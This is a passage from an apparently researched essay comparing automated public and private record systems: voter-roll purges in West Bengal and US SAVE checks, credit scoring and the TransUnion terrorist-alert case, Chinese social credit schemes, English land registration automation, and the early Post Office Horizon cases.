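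Two of the Commission's three members, Sukhbir Singh Sandhu and Vivek Joshi, also objected to its decisions at least 14 times in ten months, according to Hindustan Times' *SIR* (2026). They were concerned about who had access to ERONET and about central control of the database. Internal messages warned that technology should not restrict the powers the law gives local officers. The present government appointed both men, so their objections are hard to dismiss as party politics.

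### West Bengal's removals and appeals

West Bengal was due to vote in April 2026, and the Supreme Court found that the Commission and the state government did not trust each other. It brought in judicial officers to decide the flagged cases, about 700 of them according to The Pioneer's *West Bengal Tribunals clear 0.26% of 25 lakh voter appeals*. The official figures that Ray compiled show how the roll shrank:

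| Stage | Voters (millions) |
|---|---|
| Roll before the revision, October 2025 | 76.64 |
| No form returned | −5.82 |
| Other additions and deletions | −0.36 |
| Held back for judicial officers to decide | −6.01 |
| Restored before polling | +3.25 |
| Roll used in the election | 67.70 |

The roll lost about 8.9 million names, or 12%. In a first review, the judicial officers restored 54% of the people whose cases they received. They removed the other 2.7 million, but this does not prove that all of them were ineligible. The Wire describes a voter named Anwer who received a notice because his father's name did not match. He produced his father's entry from the 2002 roll and listed documents, including a passport, but still lost his vote.

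In March the Supreme Court had ordered appeal tribunals to be set up. International IDEA's *Electoral roll revision restricts voter participation in West Bengal polls* (2026) reports that the court ruled in April that excluded voters could vote in the election only if they won their appeals before a cut-off date. Shortly before polling, the tribunals had cleared only 1,607 voters.

By August 7 the tribunals had decided 82,782 of about 3.8 million appeals, and 75,443 of these decisions (91%) were to include the voter. The headline of Bar and Bench's *West Bengal SIR* presents this as the success rate of excluded voters. According to The Wire, that may be wrong, because only about 700,000 appeals came from people who had lost their vote. The Commission and private objectors filed the other 3.1 million to challenge somebody else's inclusion. A decision to include a voter may therefore mean either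 that a removed voter won or that an objector lost. The tribunal sided with the voter in both cases, but the first 2% of appeals may not be typical of the rest.

About two million removed voters did not appeal. They had only 15 days to do so. Some may have known they were ineligible, while others may not have understood the notice or had time to collect papers. At the early rate of 552 decisions a day, the tribunals would need about three years to decide the appeals that removed voters did file, even if they heard no others. Four tribunal judges have resigned, and the state's municipal elections are due on December 7.

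Removal from the voter rolls can now also end a person's welfare benefits, including rations. A senior official said that people who had not appealed would lose their benefits under all government schemes.

The Wire also classified the surnames on the lists of people removed after adjudication and estimated that 70% were Muslim, compared with about 24% of the state's electorate. Surnames are an imperfect guide to religion, and the gap does not prove that anybody meant to target Muslims, because rules about spelling and family size could also produce a gap. To test this, researchers would need to know which rule flagged each voter, and the Commission has not published that.

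### What the constituency figures show about the result

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India nationally, won West Bengal for the first time, with 207 of 294 seats. To work out whether the removals changed the result in a seat, let *D* be the number of people removed, *t* the share of them who would have voted, *r* the share of those votes that would have gone to the runner-up, *w* the share that would have gone to the winner, and *M* the winning margin. The seat would have changed hands if

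*D* × *t* × (*r* − *w*) > *M*.

In Rajarhat New Town, the BJP won by 316 votes after judicial officers had removed 24,132 people from the rolls. If 90% of them had voted and split 60–40 for the runner-up, the runner-up would have gained a net 4,344 votes and won. In Asansol Uttar, 14,531 people lost their vote and the margin was 11,615. Under the same assumptions, the runner-up there would have gained a net 2,616 votes and still lost.

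Ray began with the most extreme case, in which every removed person votes for the runner-up. If he counts only the voters whom judicial officers removed, the BJP loses 26 seats and keeps 181, well above the 148 needed for a majority. Adding the people recorded as moved or absent raises the loss to 69 seats and leaves the party with 138, ten short of a majority. But turnout is never 100%, and it is hard to believe that nobody in such a large group would have voted for the BJP. Under neutral assumptions, Ray finds that the party keeps its majority by more than 30 seats. He calls this an unhappy conclusion, given his political leanings.

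Joshi and Sircar (2026), in *Data analysis*, found that constituencies whose rolls shrank more tended to swing further towards the BJP. The removals could have contributed to this by excluding more of its opponents' supporters than its own, or the places with the most removals could have been moving towards the BJP for other reasons. Constituency totals cannot show whether the removals contributed, because they do not record how the removed people would have voted. The removals may well have decided some close seats, but the evidence is against the claim that they gave the BJP its majority.

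### The burden of proof in court

On May 27, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the revision in Bihar. In *Association For Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India* (2026), the judges accepted that a name on the roll is presumed valid but said that evidence can rebut this presumption. They distinguished *Lal Babu Hussein* because it concerned disputes over particular voters, where the objector must bring evidence. They held that in a general verification the Commission may ask voters for supporting material without improperly reversing the burden of proof.

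That distinction means little to a voter who cannot produce documents, because she loses her vote even though nobody has presented evidence that she is ineligible. The judges relied on safeguards to prevent this, including notice, a hearing, a reasoned order and an appeal. They also ordered the Commission to refer people it had removed as suspected non-citizens to the authority that decides citizenship.

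The judgment covered only Bihar and did not consider the discrepancy rules. On October 28 the court said it had allowed the discrepancy category in West Bengal as an interim measure and had not decided whether it was legal. Jain (2026), in *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement*, reports that the judges also asked how someone already on the 2003 list could be flagged. In September they had told the Commission to examine whether the notices in Delhi needed more filters.

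### SAVE and the search for non-citizens

American voters must be citizens, but most states let people register by swearing that they are, without showing a document. Some states check these declarations with SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a federal tool originally designed to determine whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. Election officials used to need an immigration number to look somebody up. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected SAVE to Social Security records, so that states could upload whole voter lists and search by Social Security number.

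This made it possible to check people born in the United States, but Social Security's citizenship data can be out of date. An immigrant may get a Social Security number years before becoming a citizen, and the record does not always change afterwards. SAVE can then flag a citizen because of an entry that was correct when a clerk made it. These errors come from outdated data and record matching, and can happen without machine learning.

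Texas announced in October 2025 that SAVE had identified 2,724 "potential noncitizens" among more than 18 million registered voters. The state sent the names to county officials, who were to ask for proof of citizenship and cancel the registration of anyone who did not reply within 30 days. In Travis County, which includes Austin, officials found that about a quarter of the flagged voters had already shown proof of citizenship to the state's driving licence agency. In early 2026, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that they had found at least 87 wrongly flagged voters in 29 Texas counties.

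Missouri told county clerks to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting before anyone had confirmed the results. The same investigation found hundreds of errors there. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, received a list of 74 names. On the second person's registration form, she found the initials of one of her staff, who had helped the man register at his naturalisation ceremony. More than half of the 74 turned out to be citizens.

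### Why an accurate tool can be wrong most of the time

Boone County's result may look like proof that SAVE is a very poor tool, but even a tool that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong about most of the people it flags. This happens when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a state has 1,000,000 registered voters and 100 of them are non-citizens. A tool finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 0.01% of citizens:

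- correct flags: 90% of 100 = 90;
- wrong flags: 0.01% of 999,900, or about 100;
- share of flags that are wrong: 100 ÷ (100 + 90), or about 53%.

The tool is right about 99.99% of citizens, yet more than half of the people on its list are citizens. If the state had 1,000 non-citizens, the same tool would find 900 of them and wrongly flag about 100 citizens, so only 10% of its flags would be wrong. The share of wrong flags would be lower because non-citizens would make up more of the roll, a proportion known as the base rate.

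An average error rate also doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in one group. If all 100 mistakes fell on the state's 50,000 naturalised citizens, each would have a 0.2% chance of being wrongly flagged, 20 times the average, while citizens born in the country would face no risk. A flag from a mass check should therefore lead to a search for better evidence, and should not by itself suspend anyone's right to vote.

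The example also helps in judging India's software, although the Commission was looking for several kinds of error and nobody knows how many of West Bengal's voters were ineligible. The December list had 13.1 million flagged names, and judicial officers eventually removed 2.7 million people. Even if all 2.7 million were on the December list and ineligible, they would make up only about a fifth of the names flagged.

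### Lawsuits and the 2026 midterms

The League of Women Voters and other groups sued over the expanded SAVE in September 2025, arguing that the government had broken privacy law by combining the data. In November 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend the tool during the case, although she doubted that the changes were lawful. The Justice Department has also sued many states to obtain their full voter lists, and a federal judge in California dismissed one of these cases in January 2026.

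By early 2026, more than 20 states had agreed to check their voter rolls with SAVE, or were arranging to, before that November's midterm elections. Federal law restricts systematic removals during the 90 days before a federal election, a period that began on August 5. The restriction leaves time to correct mistakes, but its scope is disputed. In October 2024, the Supreme Court let Virginia continue removing suspected non-citizens within the 90 days, without explaining why.

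### Enumerators and county clerks

In 2002, an Indian enumerator would have met Shikha Sen at home and written down the name she used. In the new revision of the voter roll, a booth-level officer could still visit her and collect her form, but could not stop the central system from flagging it. The registration officer had the legal power to clear her but no written standard for deciding whether to do so.

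American county clerks had more information because they kept the original registration forms, and some could compare a flag with other evidence before contacting the voter. Dozens of Missouri clerks complained about the errors. But clerks' authority was limited. Missouri officials wanted flagged voters blocked first, and a Texas clerk who followed the state's instructions could cancel a citizen's registration because the citizen had not answered a letter.

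The number of flags mattered as much as the rules. Lennon's office could look up 74 forms, but West Bengal's first list averaged about 44,600 names for each of the state's 294 constituencies. A registration officer who reviewed 100 names every day would have needed almost 15 months to finish. The state voted about four months after the software produced the list.

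## Reputation records: American credit files and Chinese village scores

Credit files record how people have handled their debts, and lenders, landlords, insurers and employers use them. In the United States, these files replaced the judgment of people who knew the borrower. A lender who receives a bad report usually has nothing to compare it with, because the borrower is a stranger and the report comes from a distant company, whereas American county clerks could check a flagged voter against a registration form in their own office. Points schemes in Chinese villages have had nearly the opposite effect, because they give local officials a formal record of how their neighbours behave.

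### From the shop counter to the score

In the early nineteenth century, shopkeepers gave credit to customers they knew or could ask about. New York wholesalers sold to merchants in towns they had never visited, so they could not judge credit this way. Lewis Tappan launched the first successful credit-reporting firm after the financial panic of 1837, according to a Publishers Weekly review of Josh Lauer's history *Creditworthy*. The firm relied on local correspondents, many of them lawyers, who reported on a merchant's character and habits as well as his assets.

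The historian Rowena Olegario shows in *A Culture of Credit* (2006) that these reports let merchants buy from suppliers who had never met them. The reports could also spread local prejudice to distant lenders. Correspondents were often suspicious of Jewish merchants, for example, and a supplier in another city had little chance to form a different opinion.

Lauer's *Creditworthy* dates the first bureaus for ordinary consumers to the 1870s. They too began with local knowledge, which they gathered from business owners and kept in filing cabinets. The American Historical Association (2017) reports that the three largest credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, now track nearly all adult Americans.

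Credit scores removed most of the remaining personal judgement from lending. The company Fair Isaac introduced its general-purpose FICO score in 1989. The score is a three-digit number, calculated statistically from a credit file, that predicts whether the borrower will fall behind on debts. A lender could then decide without speaking to anybody who knew the applicant. Local bankers lost some of their power to turn people away and some of their freedom to help a reliable customer with a poor file.

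### Who could borrow

Many borrowers had reason to welcome the change. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how people used to apply in person at a bank, where a loan officer decided whether to lend and at what price. Many critics saw this discretion as a source of discrimination against women and racial minorities. In 1974 Congress banned credit discrimination based on sex or marital status, and in 1976 it extended the ban to race and several other grounds.

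In a 2019 working paper, Robert Bartlett and colleagues compared online and face-to-face mortgage lenders. They found that lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more than other borrowers with the same credit risk, but that the gap was about 40% smaller at online lenders that used algorithms. Taking the decision away from loan officers seems to have reduced discrimination in pricing without ending it.

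People with short credit histories gained less. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) matched TransUnion's files on 50 million anonymised consumers to mortgage and property records. To judge whether rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage, they looked at how those people handled other debts, such as car loans. They found that scores predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, and estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times as large as in other applicants'.

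Larger errors can lead to a rejection even when the score is good. Suppose two groups are equally creditworthy on average, and a lender knows that scores are less reliable in one of them. Its best estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness is

estimate = average + *k* × (score − average), where *k* = *σ*² ÷ (*σ*² + *τ*²).

Here *σ* is the spread of true creditworthiness within each group and *τ* is the typical size of the errors in the score. Suppose *σ* is 1 in both groups. If *τ* is 0.5 in the first group, *k* is 0.8. If the errors are 2.2 times as large in the second, *τ* is 1.1 and *k* is about 0.45. An applicant from each group scores 2 points above average. The lender estimates that the first is 1.6 points above average and the second only 0.9. If it requires 1.2, it lends to the first and rejects the second, although they have the same score.

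Blattner and Nelson found that differences in the files, such as fewer past loans or a shorter history, explained about half of the gap in accuracy. Training a separate model for each group hardly helped, even with machine learning. They estimated that making scores equally precise would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half, but this would require better data about people with thin files. A lender that refuses these people a loan also denies them the chance to build a longer record.

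Newer scores are designed to include some of the missing data. In July 2025 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that buy many American mortgages, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0. This score can count rent and utility payments if they appear in the file, and its developers used machine learning to score people with little recent credit activity. Counting rent payments should help more than the machine learning, based on Blattner and Nelson's evidence.

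### Machine learning in lending and renting

More accurate predictions do not help all borrowers equally. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) summarises research on American mortgages finding that machine learning expanded credit overall but could widen the gap in interest rates between racial groups. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) attributes this research to Andreas Fuster and colleagues, who traced most of the widening to the models' flexibility. A flexible model finds patterns of risk that a simpler one misses, which can raise some borrowers' interest rates even if the model contains no stand-in for race.

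Coots and colleagues audited an online lender that approved and priced personal loans with no human involvement. They reasoned that if the lender had priced risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. They analysed 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. They estimated borrowers' gender from their names, and their race from their names and where they lived. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%.

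These results suggest that the lender gave Black borrowers and men relatively cheap loans and overcharged women for the risk they posed. The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a similar machine-learning model on the same data. Their model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Adding race and gender to the model would correct the errors, but fair-lending law forbids it. The main results cover only people who received loans from one lender, so they don't show whether the software wrongly rejected anyone.

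Landlords also buy scores. In 2021 Mary Louis applied for a flat in Massachusetts. She had a housing voucher that would cover much of the rent and references showing 16 years of on-time rent payments. SafeRent's screening software gave her a score of 324, and the landlord required 443. The management company told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. SafeRent settled a class action in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and agreed to limit its use of scores for applicants with vouchers. It had not disclosed how it calculated the scores, so it is unclear whether they involved machine learning. Louis's former landlords were best placed to judge her as a tenant, but their opinion did not affect the decision.

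### How often the files are wrong

The best national measure of errors in credit files is still a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission. In it, 1,001 people reviewed 2,968 of their own credit reports with an assistant and disputed any mistakes that could affect their credit. One in five had an error that a credit bureau then corrected. Most of these errors were minor, but about 5% of participants had errors serious enough that they might pay more for a car loan or insurance. One in 250 had a score that changed by more than 100 points.

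These figures leave out mistakes that the bureaus refused to correct. In a follow-up, the FTC surveyed 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 37 now accepted that the report was right. The other 84 still thought some of it was wrong, and half of them planned to drop their disputes.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reports in 2025, or 88% of all complaints the bureau received. In 2019, complaints about all financial products totalled 352,400. The increase does not show that files have become less accurate, because one person can complain about up to four companies in a single session, and some credit repair companies submit complaints on their customers' behalf. The CFPB adds that language models and AI agents are complicating the process further.

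Some of these complaints are probably attempts to remove valid debts. Others describe applicants who lost a job or a flat because of an error. Companies reported making a correction or giving other non-financial relief in 40% of the complaints they handled, which is too large a share to dismiss as abuse.

People with real errors in their credit files compete for attention with all the other complaints. CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) finds that the three big bureaus sent many consumers nearly identical replies and had recently taken more than 50 days on average to respond. About 90% of the people complaining about wrong information said they had already tried to fix it with the bureau. By mid-2025, Equifax had confirmed an earlier attempt for only about 37% of its complaints and TransUnion for around 30%. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint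 to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the agency says "fictitious claims" have overwhelmed the system and that it proposed cutting its complaints staff by 40% from the early 2025 level.

### Sergio Ramirez and the terrorist list

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and the salesman told Ramirez he was on "a terrorist list". According to the federal appeals court's opinion, reprinted in TransUnion's *Appendix* (2020), TransUnion had since 2002 sold lenders an alert that appeared on a credit report if the consumer's name resembled one on a US Treasury list. The list names people, including terrorists and drug traffickers, with whom American businesses may not deal.

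The software applied a fixed rule that compared only first and last names. It used no machine learning and did not even score several fields, as Telangana's household database must. TransUnion used at least one more identifier, such as a birth date or address, for all the other information it added to credit files. Ramirez was born in 1976, and his report listed the birth dates of the two men he supposedly matched, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. The salesman saw the report but refused to look into the mismatch. Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name.

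Two other companies that checked Ramirez against the same list that month correctly found no match, according to a trial court order in Justia's *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC*. TransUnion also knew about the problem from another customer, Sandra Cortez, who had sued over a false alert in 2005. In 2010, an appeals court said the company could have checked her birth date. TransUnion then required names to match exactly, which cut the rate of false alerts from about 5% to 0.5%. At the lower rate, checking a million innocent people would still produce about 5,000 false alerts. The company had no data showing that any of its alerts had been correct.

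Ramirez had trouble finding out what his file contained. TransUnion's staff told him that the file had no alert, and the copy they sent him left the alert out. A separate letter later described him as a "potential match" but did not explain how to dispute this. He cancelled a family holiday abroad. TransUnion removed the alert after he wrote to the company on a lawyer's advice.

### Why 6,332 people could not recover damages

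Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had asked for their files in the first seven months of 2011 and received the same kind of letter. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, about $60 million in total. The appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of the group had no right to sue for damages in federal court. Howe explains in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* that a plaintiff must have suffered a "concrete" harm, and that a violation of federal law is not enough by itself. TransUnion had sent the credit reports of 1,853 people to businesses during those months. The majority compared their injury to defamation, in which a false statement damages someone's reputation when another person receives it.

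TransUnion had not sent out reports on the other 6,332 people during the period. The majority compared their files to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Congress had given each consumer a right to careful record-keeping, and that violating it was enough to support a lawsuit.

One weakness in the comparison with a desk drawer is that TransUnion kept these files to sell reports from them, while most people who put away an insulting letter do not plan to sell it. A wrong alert could reach a lender as soon as the person applied for a loan. The majority left room for court orders to prevent imminent harm, and consumers can still dispute an entry. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) adds that people who cannot sue in federal court may be able to sue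 in state court. But the ruling removed 77% of the group from the damages claim, which gives companies less financial reason to look for errors before a customer sees them.

It can also be hard to tell which entries nobody has read. TransUnion settled in 2022 for $9 million, or more than $2,200 for each eligible person. Members of the larger group could join if they showed that a business had received their alert. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re* (2022), 305 of them filed claims and the settlement administrator accepted 147. TransUnion's records had apparently missed those disclosures. Other people's alerts may also have been disclosed without their knowing which businesses had seen their files.

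A wrong entry in a Torrens land register can do harm before anyone reads it, whereas a false alert in a credit file does harm only when someone relies on it. By then, the applicant may be at a car dealership with no time to correct the alert.

### China's blacklists

Chinese social credit covers court and regulatory blacklists, files on companies, and points schemes in some cities and villages. Western accounts often describe it as a single score that a computer gives to every citizen, but no such national score exists. Zhima Credit, a score that Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group launched in 2015, is a separate private product.

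The best-known blacklist names "judgment defaulters", people whom a court has judged able but unwilling to obey its ruling. Most of them owe money. They cannot buy tickets for planes or high-speed trains or send their children to expensive private schools. The reasoning is that people who can afford luxuries can pay their debts. The list works by fixed rules. A court makes each entry, and ticket sellers check buyers' identity numbers against the list, so they are less likely than TransUnion was to confuse two people with the same name.

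The entry can still depend on a judge's opinion of someone's sincerity. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 on Li Xiaolin, a lawyer who learned he was on the list when he tried to buy a plane ticket home from a work trip. A court had ordered him to apologize in writing, and he did, but the court considered the apology insincere.

Much of the rest of the system concerns businesses. Each company has an 18-digit code that links its licences, fines and other official records. Regulators can use these records to decide which companies to inspect more often, and they publish separate blacklists for offences such as serious tax evasion and failing to pay migrant workers.

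### Points in Rongcheng and the villages

Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, has the most famous points scheme. The journalist Simina Mistreanu described it in Foreign Policy in 2018. Residents started with 1,000 points and were graded from AAA to D. They lost five points for a traffic ticket and gained 30 for a city award, such as one for a heroic act. People with the top grade could hire public bicycles without a deposit, pay less for winter heating and get better terms on bank loans.

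Some of these entries came from official databases, and others came from residents appointed to record what their neighbours did. Neighbourhoods and villages could also add their own rules. A traffic fine leaves a record that the driver can challenge, but a note that someone treated a relative badly depends largely on who wrote it and whom the village officials believe.

Points schemes, many of them unconnected to the national blacklists, have also spread to villages elsewhere. China's agriculture ministry encouraged their use in 2020. In a typical scheme, a household earns points for keeping its yard tidy, sorting its rubbish or volunteering, and may lose them for quarrelling or holding an extravagant wedding. Families can exchange points for soap, towels and other household goods at a "points supermarket". A village can run most of this with a notebook or a phone app.

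Village cadres (local Party and government officials) usually run the scheme or choose who does. They could always praise or scold their neighbours, but a register lets them attach rewards to their opinions and show the results to the township government above them. In this respect, a cadre who inspects a yard resembles the government agents who decided whether Native American landholders were "competent". In its guidance, the ministry expects villagers to help set the rules, which could limit favouritism. Their involvement would help most in villages where residents can also appeal a deduction to someone other than the cadre who made it.

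The prizes are often small, so most schemes probably give cadres only modest power. Scores matter more where they affect a loan or a share of the village's income. Public opinion seems favourable. In a 2018 online survey of 2,209 people, the political scientist Genia Kostka found that 80% approved of social credit schemes, with the strongest support among wealthier, better-educated and urban people. The survey is weaker evidence of what poor villagers who depend on their cadres think, and some respondents may have hesitated to criticise a government policy.

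The central government has tried to restrain local penalties. In 2019 officials said cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them, and Rongcheng later made its scheme voluntary. In March 2025 the central Party and government offices issued guidelines with 23 measures for the whole social credit system. The guidelines call for common national rules, more sharing of records between departments, penalties based in law and a clearer way for people and companies to repair their records, but they do not create a national score for citizens.

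These guidelines should make it harder for a city to create its own blacklist. They are less likely to change how a cadre awards points for a tidy yard, because a village can treat its scheme as self-government and offer only rewards. A family that receives fewer points than its neighbours has not been formally punished, so it may have no penalty to appeal.

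## England and Wales: an automated land register and the Post Office accounts

Homeowners in England and Wales have clearer remedies than families in a Chinese points scheme. If they lose a house because of a wrong entry in the land register, they can ask the registry or a court to correct the entry, and the registry compensates people for losses caused by its mistakes. Yet courts in the same legal system convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, largely because accounting software showed shortfalls in their accounts.

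### How an entry creates an owner

HM Land Registry keeps more than 27 million titles, covering over 90% of the land in England and Wales. Its register is close to the conclusive grade, so under the Land Registration Act 2002 even a forger holds the legal title once registered as owner.

Suppose a forger gets the registry to put Ann's house in his name and then sells it to Ben, who suspects nothing. Once the registry enters Ben's name, he owns the house. Ann can ask the registry or a court to rectify the register. If Ben has moved in, the Act protects him unless his fraud or carelessness contributed to the mistake or it would be unjust not to correct it. If Ann never moved out, she will usually get her title back.

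Whoever loses can claim an indemnity without proving that the registry was careless, although claimants who were careless themselves may get less or nothing. Under the Act, the limit on the payment is more generous for a buyer who relied on the register than for an owner who did nothing wrong. Say the house was worth £200,000 when the mistake went onto the register and £400,000 when the dispute ends. If Ann gets the house back, Ben can claim up to £400,000, but if Ben keeps it, Ann can claim only up to £200,000, plus interest.

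An owner can also lose a claim by waiting too long. In *Rashid v Nasrullah* (2018), a man had used a forged transfer in 1989 to become the registered owner of Nasrullah's property, and he gave it to his son the next year. Nasrullah later sought rectification, but the Court of Appeal refused it because the son had possessed the property for more than 12 years. The court applied the older time limits from before the 2002 Act, so a similar case today could end differently.

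The registry sometimes resists paying. In *Swift 1st v Chief Land Registrar* (2015), a forger had mortgaged a woman's home to a lender, which agreed to give up the mortgage and asked the registry for an indemnity. The registry argued that the lender had lost nothing, because its mortgage had never been enforceable against the woman living there. The Court of Appeal ruled for the lender.

### What the mistakes cost

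HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) shows that the registry paid £2,441,709 for 775 claims in the year to March 2026, up from £1,623,932 for 745 claims the year before. Most payments were small, but five fraud and forgery claims accounted for 38% of the money, including £580,183 for one forged transfer. Another 37% went to 80 claims about wrong or missing register entries.

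Claimants often get less than they ask for. The registry settled 775 claims for £2.4 million after valuing them at up to £5.8 million, and it settled another 278 for nothing. The scheme costs the registry little, as the year's payments came to less than half a percent of its £500.6 million income.

Known fraud is rare. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) reports that staff identified 86 fraudulent applications among 4,429,092 in 2024–25, or about one in 51,500. This count excludes forgeries not yet noticed, and the registry accepts that fraud can take time to detect.

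In both of the prevented frauds the registry describes, the owners exposed the forgery. One pair of owners received an automatic email about an application to transfer their bungalow. They went to look and found that someone had changed the locks and put up a For Sale sign. In the other case, the owner of a terraced house told the registry that they had never applied for the £200,000 mortgage it was about to record. The registry cancelled both applications.

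The email service, Property Alert, relies on owners to act as local verifiers. It is free, but owners have to sign up. By March 2026 it had just over 900,000 active accounts, roughly one for every 30 titles, though one account can cover several properties.

### Which changes are already automatic

In 2022, software handled 29% of the roughly 18,000 daily applications to change an existing title, according to HM Land Registry's *Making our services more efficient* (2022). Most of these removed a mortgage from the register. Since then the registry has fully automated several other simple changes. Its *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025) gives the example of taking a dead owner's name off a title. In 2025–26 it added the severance of joint tenancies, which lets co-owners hold separate shares that they can leave to different heirs.

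Even these modest changes can go wrong. If an application named the wrong person as dead, software could remove a living co-owner from the register, much as Haryana's system stopped the pensions of living people. The English owner would have a clearer remedy, through rectification and a claim for any loss.

In a business plan published in March, HM Land Registry (2026) promised to automate residential mortgage applications in 2026–27. In a strategy published the previous November, HM Land Registry (2025) said it expected to have automated many simple requests by 2030, including straightforward sales of homes already on the register. By 2035 it wants to automate almost all simple requests and make them nearly instant. Software would also process more of the complex cases, with experts checking its work and making decisions.

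The registry has missed this kind of target before. Its 2022 strategy aimed to automate up to 70% of all updates from end to end by 2025, according to Money Age's *Land Registry launches plans for improved automated system*. According to the 2025 strategy, about 1 million updates a year are near-instant, around a quarter of the 4 million individual updates the registry received in 2024–25. The two measures may differ slightly, but not by enough to explain the gap.

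Old records are one obstacle to automation, because much of the register is text that software can't easily use and the maps are kept in a separate system. The registry also lost experienced staff when it cut its workforce from almost 8,000 to fewer than 4,000 between 2007 and 2017, though it has since rebuilt to about 7,000. The law firm Linklaters expects that for several years some applications will be fast and others slow, and thinks complex and valuable registrations will still need human judgement.

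The registry describes its AI tools separately from most of this automation, so the automatic changes probably rely largely on fixed rules. Since January 2026, all staff have had an AI assistant that searches the registry's guidance. The registry says this takes half as long as a traditional search. Caseworkers still make the decisions, but a wrong answer from the assistant could lead many of them to make the same mistake.

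Automation has also begun to replace the witness to a deed. Since August 2025 the registry has been ready to accept qualified electronic signatures. A provider first verifies the signer's identity, using checks such as facial recognition, and the deed then needs no witness. This should make it harder to forge a signature with an invented witness, but it also removes someone who was in the room and might have noticed that an elderly owner was under pressure.

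### The AI tool that reads council records

AI is more directly involved in a second register, which covers local land charges. These are restrictions and obligations that stay with a property, such as tree preservation orders and planning conditions. Local councils have kept these records, and buyers search them before completing a purchase. Under the Infrastructure Act 2015, responsibility for the registers is passing to HM Land Registry, which is combining more than 25 million records from 331 councils into a single register. By March 2026 it had moved over 9 million charges from 147 councils. It has delayed completion until spring 2029 to allow more time for checking.

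HM Land Registry's *Transforming local land charges migrations with AI* (2026) describes how its tool handles local land charges records. Optical character recognition turns images of pages into text. A large language model and several purpose-built models then help to find the relevant information and structure it into records. Controls are meant to stop the system from inventing facts or copying in stray text, such as on-screen menus. One person runs the process, and a separate team checks the results.

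The London borough of Newham was the first council whose written records the registry processed with the tool. The registry had estimated that the job would take 20 people three months, but with the tool it took four people four weeks, or about one-fifteenth of the labour. The registry has also used the tool for Dacorum and Cotswold councils. These results apply to records that suited the tool, and the registry is still working on handwriting and poor scans.

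The registry says that every batch of Newham's data passed its quality checks the first time and that typing errors such as O for zero are "a thing of the past". Preventing such errors would help people like Basingh Munda, the farmer whose record in Jharkhand lost a digit. But the registry did not publish an error rate with these results, and data can pass a check and still contain errors. If a team checks 1,000 random records and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%, because at that rate 5% of such samples would contain no errors. Across the roughly 16 million records still to be moved, that would be about 48,000 mistakes.

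Under the Local Land Charges Act 1975, a charge binds the land even if the register omits it. The omission can be expensive for a buyer, but the buyer can claim compensation for the loss. As with the title register, the person who relied on the record does not have to bear the whole cost of the mistake.

Councils lose the official register and the fees for searching it. An official search of the registry costs £15, and most buyers get the result at once instead of waiting days. Councils still make the planning decisions and tree orders that create new land charges, and still answer buyers' questions on subjects such as roads and building control, so they keep much of the power to decide what may happen on a piece of land. They may gradually lose the staff who understood their old files, which would matter if somebody later questioned how the AI tool had read one.

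Other European registrars are also considering how much to use AI. In June 2026, a working group of the European Land Registry Association provisionally concluded that AI should support registrars, not replace them. The association's slides, *AI Working Group* (2026), suggest using AI to check that applications are complete, extract data, and compare a new entry with the deed. They also warn that a document's layout can mislead AI, that AI can invent information, and that staff may trust it too readily. The group plans to draft voluntary guidelines in 2027.

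The slides distinguish between assisted and automated decisions. Newham's migration was assisted, because people checked the output. Near-instant registration of a house sale would be automated, unless somebody reviewed it before it took effect. HM Land Registry's plan for complex cases fits the association's view fairly well, but its plan for simple cases goes beyond that view.

### Horizon and the missing money

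Sub-postmasters run local post offices as independent businesses, often inside a village shop. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the state-owned Post Office. Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. It used no machine learning.

If the cash in the branch fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster. Many sub-postmasters paid it from their savings. But bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

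Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, repeatedly called the helpline about losses he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. In 2007 a judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show they were wrong. Castleton, who represented himself, could not. The judge also ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

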